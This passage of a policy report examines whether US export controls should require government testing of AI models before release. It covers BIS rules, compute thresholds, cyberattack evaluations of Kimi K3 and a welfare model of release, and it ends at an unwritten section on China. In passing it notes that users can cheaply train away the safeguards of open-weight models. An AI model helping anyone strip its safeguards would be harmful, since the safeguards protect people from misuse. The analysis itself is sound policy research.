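# Government testing of AI models before release as a tool of export control, and why the United States has resisted it

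## Export controls and AI models: the background

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian products that also have military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

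The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled AI through hardware, imposing export controls in October 2022 on the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened them. A rule of January 2025 would have extended controls to the largest models themselves, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to press reports, officials were worried that the models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

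An export control on models with a particular ability is of little use unless the government knows which models have it. One way to find out is to test each model before release, meaning before anyone outside the company can download it or use it over a network. When a government does this, the test is called an ex ante assessment. American agencies test models, but no federal law requires developers to submit them for testing before release.

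### How a US export control works

Everything inside the United States is "subject to the EAR", as are all items of American origin anywhere in the world and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The phrase means only that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states explicitly that an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence.

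Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and describes a kind of item by its technical parameters. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment and components rather than software or know-how, and the last three digits identify the entry. Items that no entry describes fall into a residual class, EAR99, and exporters can ship most of them without a licence. BIS also keeps a holding category, the 0Y521 series, for items that it wants to control while it decides where they belong on the list. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), suggested that BIS could use this category for AI models once the agency has identified the technical parameters that concern it.

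Exporters, rather than the government, normally determine where their products fall on the control list. *Classify your item*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives three ways to find a product's classification number: ask the manufacturer, work it out oneself, or ask BIS for an official classification. BIS's rules require anyone requesting an official classification to propose one and justify it from the parameters in the list entry, or explain why they could not. The information about a product therefore comes initially from the company that made it, and BIS does not routinely test products in a laboratory.

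Once an item has a classification number, whether it needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The November 2026 chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses all three tests. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they also need one to send the chips to a data centre in any country if the centre will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS can also make a licence easier or harder to get without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy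 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review of applications.

Sharing controlled technology or source code within the United States can count as an export. If a company in California shows either to an engineer who is a foreign person (broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident), BIS treats this as an export to the engineer's country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export, and it matters to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. The regulations call the disclosure a "release", defined narrowly as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing on such material in speech or writing. AI developers use the word differently, to mean making a model available for others to use.

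The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can create a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by telling a single company that named exports now need a licence. Its regulation on military-intelligence uses describes this as informing the company "individually by specific notice", and exporters call the notice an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, keeps them private, and often follows them with a public rule. The order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it named no particular customer and applied to every foreign person in the world.

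A large exclusion from the EAR covers software and technology that someone has already published, whatever they can do. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, defines "published" as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting on an open website is enough. The government has made exceptions when it thought the stakes were high enough, including for certain encryption software and for computer files from which a machine tool can produce a gun. It has made no such exception for AI models.

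### How a model reaches a foreign user

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish them for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access (closed-weight models).

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. People copy the file, run it on their own machines and train it further, and a later order to the developer does not affect those copies. Publication also removes the model from the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), provided that its licence lets people redistribute it freely.

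A developer can instead place a copy of a closed model in a data centre abroad, for example to serve customers nearby. Sending the weights out of the country appears to be an ordinary export. Files that stay encrypted from end to end and are not stored in an arms-embargoed country are exempt, but the exemption covers sending and storing the file, and a model has to be decrypted to run. The developer can reverse this step by having the copy deleted, provided that it trusts the operator of the data centre and no one has stolen the file in the meantime.

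Most foreign users of closed models have no access to the weights. They send a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answer. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard this as an export. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) wrote that a company which only provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to a foreigner who runs a program on an American server, though it left open that some technology might be exported in the process.

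Whether that is still the law is disputed. The order to Anthropic rested on the view that giving a foreigner access over a network is legally a release. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq called this view novel and pointed out that the old opinions were still on BIS's website. It also took the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the bill would clarify BIS's authority over cloud services and might also change how BIS reads its authority over access to AI models.

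The bill was still not law in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access to chips by regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called this a significant exception to the 2009 advice and doubted that BIS had the authority for all of it. The rule covers chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and does not restrict models.

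Network access is the easiest of these routes to close, whatever its legal status. When the June order arrived, Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes the episode as proof that a producing country can withdraw access within days, even from allies. But a user who has already obtained working attack code from a model still has it after access ends.

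### Why a model is harder to classify than a chip

Self-classification works for chips because BIS controls a property that the maker designs in. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An engineer can compute this from the data sheet, an official can check the calculation, and the result holds for every chip of that type. The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP for a data centre's restricted customers. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a figure from the news site TechCrunch that puts this limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which works out to some 16,000 TPP per chip.

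A model's data sheet does not list the abilities that worry governments. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Those figures do not show whether it can break into a company's network, so Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had to make it try. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results. In a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code through any of 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, while the best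 closed models did so with about twenty.

The testers ran the closed American models without their safeguards, the filters and monitoring that normally limit what a customer can get out of them. These numbers therefore compare what the models are able to do, and an ordinary customer would have found the closed American models more restricted.

Until a developer tests a new model, it knows little more than the government about what the model can do. Its engineers choose the model's size and training data, but they do not program each ability individually. This disrupts the division of labour on which the EAR rely. If a list entry described a model by its skill at hacking, the exporter could not fill in the form until it had run an evaluation, and BIS would have to trust the result or run its own. The rule of January 2025 avoided this problem by describing models by the amount of computation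 used to train them, which the developer knows without testing. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that BIS believed no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

### Testing, a duty to test, and permission to release

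People who argue about government testing are often arguing about different policies. A test by itself only measures a model and binds nobody. For example, no licence depended on Kimi K3's score in the assessment that the institutes published on 23 July. Moonshot had already scheduled the weights for release by 27 July.

A duty to test legally requires a developer to submit its model to an examiner, or to test the model in-house and report the results. The developer can remain free to release the model whatever the tests find. Some of the bills in Congress tend toward this approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

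A licence requirement is different again, because the developer must wait for approval. It can exist without a duty to test. The June order, for example, required Anthropic to get permission to serve foreign users, although no rule had required it to submit either model for examination beforehand. A power to halt a release, which the business group Leadership Now Project has urged Congress to create, is similar, but the developer may go ahead unless ordered to stop.

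An argument for one of these measures may do nothing for the others. That tests are informative does not show that a company should need permission to release a model, and the delays of a licensing system are no objection to a test that runs alongside the developer's own. The question is whether the United States should make ex ante assessment compulsory as part of its export controls on AI models, and why it has so far chosen not to. These are the main dates:

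- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes wider controls on advanced chips.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which includes a control on model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- 12 January 2026: the House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary cooperation on new models.
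- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to seek licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: the department lifts the restrictions, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- 19 November 2026: the rule on remote access to chips, which also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, takes effect, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

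## Whether controlling a capability requires testing before release

The argument for making ex ante assessment compulsory has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The government wants to control an ability, such as breaking into computer networks.
2. Nobody can tell whether a model has that ability from its inputs: its size, its training data and the computing power that went into training it.
3. Some releases are irreversible.
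4. The developer has reasons to report less ability than its model has.
5. Therefore someone other than the developer must test the model before release.

The conclusion does not require a government to do the testing, so a private auditor could do it. The argument also depends on the assumptions that a test would find the ability and that holding back a dangerous model would do some good. Holding it back would do little good if the people the government fears could soon get a similar model elsewhere.

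### How well supported the premises are

Whether a control targets a capability depends on the government's goal, and American policy has been inconsistent about that goal. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that Washington never settled what harm its AI controls were supposed to prevent. It notes that when the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, the department talked about burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy rather than any misuse. If a control is meant to preserve an American lead in computing power, a test of hacking skill is irrelevant.

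There is good evidence, with exceptions, that the inputs to a model's training do not reveal its abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) used data from earlier studies and found that, more often than not, performance on particular tasks did not improve predictably as models grew. Performance showed no trend on some tasks, fell before it rose on others, and jumped suddenly on others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Developers also train models further after the main training run, which can bring out latent abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, as a result, models trained with similar amounts of computation differ widely in what they can do.

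Developers can sometimes predict a model's capabilities without testing it, which matters for deciding which models need a test. In controlled settings, accuracy often follows a simple formula in training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have known those capabilities in advance. A developer can therefore make a fair guess about a new model if its perplexity matches that of a model someone has already tested. This comparison isn't possible for a model that predicts text better than all its predecessors, and governments worry most about these models.

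The premise about developers' incentives is the most contested. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues that regulators should approve frontier models before release, describes developers as not particularly forthcoming about safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the example of Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, explains that a company might do this because publishing can attract users and make its model a technical standard, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

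But developers do sometimes volunteer bad news. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biology (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). This is evidence against a general habit of concealment, but weaker evidence about how companies would behave under a licensing system, because no export licence depended on those disclosures. If a high score meant waiting for a licence, the same companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly. A company that sells access to a closed model also has an opposing incentive, because it profits from keeping the model closed, and Commey points out that it may want more restriction than is good for society.

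### What can be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall or control the copies, which is a strong argument for testing the model first. The developer also can no longer rely on the model's safeguards, because users can cheaply train them away. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded in 2024 that restrictions on open weights work best before a capability first appears in an open model. It did not think the evidence then justified any restriction, but it recommended that the government define which models should undergo testing before publication.

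Publishing a model does not immediately give everyone its capabilities. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a system of at least 64 AI chips, so a small criminal group that downloads the model may lack the hardware to run it, at least until someone produces a smaller version.

The argument for testing before release is weaker when users reach the model over a network, because the developer can switch it off. But switching it off does not remove attack code that users have already obtained or undo harm they have already done. If thieves have used the model to copy a company's files, for example, taking it offline the next day does not undo the theft.

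The other is any model trained on the outputs, through a technique called distillation. A rival sends the model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never needs the weights, and its copy keeps working after the original goes offline. If the rival then publishes its model's weights, network access to one model has led to the irreversible release of another. Tech Policy Press reports that administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Just Security has argued that a model's outputs can be controlled technology, so the law may already cover some of them, but it cannot bring back answers that have left the country.

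Distillation weakens the case for relying on withdrawal but does not eliminate it. A rival needs time to collect the model's answers, and a developer that notices the traffic can cut it off. The copy may also lack the capability at issue. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for another at finding software flaws and still be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own.

### The alternatives to a test before release

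The least burdensome alternative is self-classification, which export law already uses for most products. The developer would classify its own model and pay a penalty if it got the classification wrong. This relies on the party that knows the model best. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers have more information than regulators, have it earlier, and would find some of it hard to pass on. It treats this as a reason to prefer safety cases, in which the developer has to argue from evidence that its model is safe enough.

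A penalty deters a developer from concealing a model's ability if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from concealment. For open weights that chance is high, because anyone can download the model and test it, but by then copies have spread widely. A penalty also does nothing about an ability the developer missed. Self-classification is enough when the model stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still correct a mistake, or when a routine published test detects the ability.

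China has adopted a form of self-reporting. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Officials learn who is exporting what, but not what a model can do.

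Training compute is a proxy for capability that officials can check without running the model, and it identifies the largest new models early. It misses small specialised models and abilities that come from later training. NTIA recommended it only as a first step in finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, and it is adequate for that purpose. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on training compute and excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding pointed out. The rule therefore did not apply to the releases that are hardest to reverse.

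Recalling a model after release is useless if its weights are open. For a closed model, recall can replace testing before release if someone notices the dangerous capability quickly and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. But officials still have to assess in a hurry whether the reported danger is real, as with Fable 5 in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the government's use of blunt emergency controls to the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating claims of danger.

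A developer can also screen its customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run so they can refuse orders for known pathogens. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, thinks the debate undervalues controls at the point of access, such as identity systems and monitoring. Screening catches customers who are on a list or who ask for obviously harmful things, but it misses people who buy access through an intermediary. Nationality checks also miss Americans who mean harm.

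Screening customers becomes harder as their number grows. The November 2026 chip rule requires suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to tell a supplier, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A supplier can identify a few large tenants, but Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not identify every user of a public service. Screening is enough when the developer offers a dangerous ability only to a small number of verified customers, but somebody must first find out which model has the ability. Just Security has warned that a duty to identify users of open-weight models would destroy the open access that defines such models.

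Independent private auditors are the closest substitute for a government test, since they can examine a model before release and have no stake in selling it. NTIA treated independent and government audits as acceptable alternatives for certain closed models. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to find problems, and can examine only what the developer lets it see. Gupta and Reddie therefore propose that CAISI design the tests and use the results to set export thresholds.

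Under Executive Order 14409, the level of cyber capability that makes a model a matter of special concern is classified, so a private auditor without a security clearance could not tell whether a model had reached it. Private audits are enough when the threshold is public, the auditor has full access, and the government can check the auditor's work.

Unlike tests of American models, chip controls can affect the models that other countries will build. They have also become the main published American control on AI, since the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. But Gupta and Reddie report that Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export limits. Chip controls also don't prevent foreigners from using an American model over the network, because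 the developer supplies the chips. They are enough only when a capability requires a large cluster both to create and to use, and when foreign users cannot access a hosted model or rent chips.

### A welfare model of release

None of these comparisons settles what to do with a model once its abilities are known. Commey starts at that point, with a developer that already has a dangerous model and four possible policies:

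- keep the model behind a controlled service;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights now, with safeguards;
- publish them now with minimal restrictions.

The policies affect three groups. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Commey assumes sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The illustrative baseline sets these rates at 0.95 and 0.70, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

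Welfare in the model is the benefit of access minus the harm, added up over time, with later years counting for less. Harm rises as attackers gain capability relative to defenders, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. Publishing the weights also causes a one-time loss, because nobody can recall them.

If the developer withholds the model, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ has the capability for an expected discounted time of λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the discount rate. In the baseline case, where ρ is 0.35, this is about 2.09 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 years for defenders. Withholding the model therefore favours attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But publication also gives opportunists the capability, so this effect alone does not make publication the better policy.

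Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders the AI model 1.72 years early and then publish it. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted publication. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Narrower ranges for the assumptions reduced the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ranges raised it to 32.3%. Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these results cannot show which policy is right for any actual release.

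Two models that score the same on a capability test can warrant different release decisions. Suppose that a model would add one unit of capability to anyone who has it, that attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that defenders find them at a rate of 1.5. After one year, publication would have raised the attackers' expected capability by 0.82 units and the defenders' by only 0.22, since most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. For a second model with the two rates swapped, publication would mainly help the defenders.

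The formulas also show that a short delay achieves little by itself. Suppose selected defenders receive the model during a month-long government test. At Commey's baseline rates, a typical defender has about an 18% chance of having protection in place before the month ends and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders do not receive the model, the delay gives them no head start with it.

### When a test pays for its delay

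The value of a government test depends on whether attackers have substitutes for the model being tested. In a hypothetical example, a developer will publish a model's weights unless the test finds a dangerous ability. In case A, foreign attackers have no good substitute. In case B, a foreign company is about to publish a comparable model.

| Invented quantity | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the dangerous ability | 5% | 5% |
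| Chance that the test finds the ability if it is there | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a false alarm if it is not | 10% | 10% |
| Harm if the developer publishes a dangerous model | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of that harm that withholding the weights prevents | 90% | 20% |
| Cost of the delay | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of withholding any model | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Expected harm prevented** | $360 million | $80 million |
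| **Expected cost** | $127 million | $127 million |
| **Net value of the test** | +$233 million | −$47 million |

In case A, the expected harm prevented is 5% × 80% × 90% × $10 billion, or $360 million. Counting false alarms, the test leads the government to withhold 13.5% of such models, which costs an average of $27 million on top of the cost of the delay. In case B, the test is just as accurate and the model just as dangerous, but the test loses money. If the other numbers stay the same, the test breaks even when withholding the weights prevents about 32% of the harm.

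To estimate that percentage, officials have to find out what else is available and how soon a substitute will arrive, which testing the model cannot show. NTIA urged the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. As the lag shrinks, withholding a model prevents less harm, so the same test becomes less useful.

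### When a government test is necessary, useful or idle

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights or hand over a copy it cannot get back, a government test before release is necessary if four other conditions hold: the model goes beyond any already tested, attackers will not soon have an adequate substitute, no private auditor has enough independence and access to do the job, and the government can stop the release if the result is bad. For a model that people use only over a network, a test before release is necessary if someone with a few days of access could do damage too severe to risk.

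In most other cases involving closed models, a test before release is useful but not necessary. The developer can monitor use and withdraw access, so a test mainly reduces the harm done before anyone notices a problem. It also gives warning of what open models may be able to do some months later.

A test does not work as an export control if no decision depends on its result. This happens when the government cannot delay the release, when it would allow the release whatever the test found, or when an equally capable model is already free to download. The assessment of Kimi K3 could not delay Moonshot's release, so it did not work as an export control, but it could still help defenders decide what to protect first.

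## Choosing which models to examine: compute, size and rank

Finding out how well Kimi K3 could break into computers took two government institutes and a simulated corporate network. No agency can give that much attention to every new model, so a system of ex ante assessment needs a trigger, a quick rule for choosing which models to test. The rule has to use facts known before testing starts. The United States wrote one such fact, the amount of computation used in training, into its export rules in January 2025. In October 2026 China published a draft that uses computation, a model's parameter count and its rank among rival models.

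Both governments meant to use these simple measures to decide which models need an export licence. Licensing requires a more accurate measure than choosing models to test does, and this causes much of the trouble with both schemes.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The American scheme was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It added an entry to the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the parameters (all the values a model learns in training, including its weights) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. The entry did not cover access over a network, so foreign customers could still use the largest American models through an app or a programming interface.

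BIS wanted to control the best-performing models, and it called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that, for a given model design, more computation goes with better results. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because controlling smaller models would have achieved nothing, since companies already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered models of the same class. Executive Order 14110 had also used 10²⁶ in 2023 to decide which developers had to report their training runs. BIS relied on government experts for the claim that models above the threshold would be dangerous. These experts expected the next generation to make harmful activities much easier. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they appeared.

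An American company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including Canada. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval for 18 friendly places (Canada, twelve European countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and a presumption of denial for everywhere else.

A licence exception removed most of the burden for companies from the United States and those 18 places. Such a company could receive the weights without a licence almost anywhere if it took specified security measures, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Japanese company could therefore keep a copy in a data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company in the same building would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. The rule also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to these companies' employees, so a laboratory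 in California could let its foreign engineers work on the weights.

The rule could also cover weights made abroad. BIS uses foreign direct product rules to control foreign goods made with American technology, and it extended this approach to models. If a foreign developer trained a closed model above the compute threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that nobody could train on that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

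That reasoning weakens as other chips become available. China Telecom pre-trained its model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei processors, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The rule would have exempted Xing4.1-Preview anyway, because it is an open-weight model. If a closed model above the threshold had been trained the same way, whether the rule applied would have depended on whether American technology had helped to make the Huawei chips.

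BIS exempted all open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Those benefits included research by small groups on safety and on defence against cyberattacks. Developers could also adapt an open model and keep the result private without a licence, up to a limit. The preamble set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations and the control-list entry set it at 2.5 × 10²⁵, with a higher limit in some cases for the largest models.

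### Closed models weaker than the best open one

There is little point in restricting a closed model if anyone can download a better one, so BIS exempted closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy were to determine which models qualified.

Nobody can compare the power of two models by counting operations, so at this point a rule designed to avoid testing seemed to need it. The control-list entry dealt with the difficulty in a roundabout way:

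1. Find the most advanced model whose weights are public, going by a combination of widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt every model whose training took fewer operations than that.

Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not need a licence, even though it exceeds the ordinary threshold, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would. The exporter needs to know only its own model's operation count and the government's figure. Officials still have to compare capabilities, but only among open models, which they can download without permission. An exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion, if the two agencies had published one. Otherwise it could ask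 BIS to classify the model.

The exemption was workable, but it no longer did quite what the preamble described. A company with secret training methods might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model better than any open one, and the entry would have exempted it. This was more than a remote possibility, because BIS itself wrote that private advances in method let closed developers get more capability out of the same computation. Conversely, a wasteful training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations that produced a poor model would have stayed under control. Catching the first kind of mistake would have meant testing the closed model before export, which the rule did not require.

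BIS also specified that the government's number should not fall as training methods improve. Without that provision, a model exempt in March could have needed a licence in June because someone had published a better training method. The provision made the exemption predictable for exporters, but over time the number would become a less accurate guide to what a well-run laboratory could achieve with that much computation.

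### Unenforced, then repealed

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations. The title of a Mondaq article wrongly called the announcement a rescission. As late as July 2026, the Federal Register's online record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still linked to a regulatory agenda entry called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which showed only that the government planned to rescind it.

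For about eighteen months, ECCN 4E091 remained law although BIS had promised not to enforce it. This mattered to exporters because an agency can withdraw such a promise more easily than it can write a new rule. The uncertainty ended only with the repeal in November 2026. BIS therefore never enforced a compute threshold for models, so any judgement of how well one works has to rely on the rule's text and on what researchers know about compute.

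### Counting the operations

The entry came with a method of counting. Take a simple layer of a model with N parameters. When a piece of data passes forward through it, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The training program then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, and that takes another 4N. One piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost

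C = 6ND

where C is the total number of training operations. For a language model, D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is under the line. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the model is over it. The crossing point lies at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Nobody would expect 13% more text to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, and a developer that wanted to avoid the licence requirement could simply stop a little early.

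The rule counted later training as well as the main run, so a developer trying to stay under the threshold would have had to end the main run with operations to spare. The developer of the 15-trillion-token model would have had 10²⁵ operations left for fine-tuning before it reached the threshold. The rule did not count the work of collecting and selecting the training data.

To close a loophole, developers also had to count some of the computation behind training data written by another model. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished text that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating it. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. For example, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of the limit. If half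 of its training text comes from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, adding those operations puts the smaller model over the limit, so it needs a licence.

This was a sensible answer to distillation within one company, which knows how it trained both models. It would have been hard to apply to a rival that had distilled another company's model, because developers of closed models seldom publish their operation counts and the rival could not have calculated the total.

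The formula is also easy to misapply to the sparse designs that many large models now use. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so N is roughly the number of active parameters. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. If it had trained on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the count would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is about seventeen times too high.

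### What the count misses

Ranking models by training compute can put a less capable model above a more capable one, even when the compute is measured exactly. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released a few months earlier. A licensing threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5. Epoch's finding is only probable because OpenAI does not publish the figures. A government could require developers to disclose them, but that would not correct the ranking.

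This is partly because, as BIS itself noted, performance rises with compute for a fixed model design, but designs differ between companies and change from year to year. *Prescriptive Scaling* found that further training after the main run widens the differences. A training count also excludes the computation that a model uses while it answers. A model that works on a problem for hours may solve things that it would get wrong in a few seconds, but its training count is the same in both cases.

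A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several times over each year. As this continues, 10²⁶ operations will become an ordinary amount, and the threshold will cover many models that nobody worries about. Meanwhile, better methods will allow developers to produce a given dangerous ability with less computation, so some models that have it will fall below the threshold. Exempting models weaker than the best open model helps with the first problem but not the second.

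Compute is useful for choosing which models to test because it is known before a model's abilities can be measured. Developers set a compute budget before they begin a large training run, which takes several months and thousands of advanced chips. Officials who know the budget can arrange access, staff and equipment while the model is still in training. If they wait until they can measure what the model does, its developer may be within weeks of releasing it.

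### China's draft list

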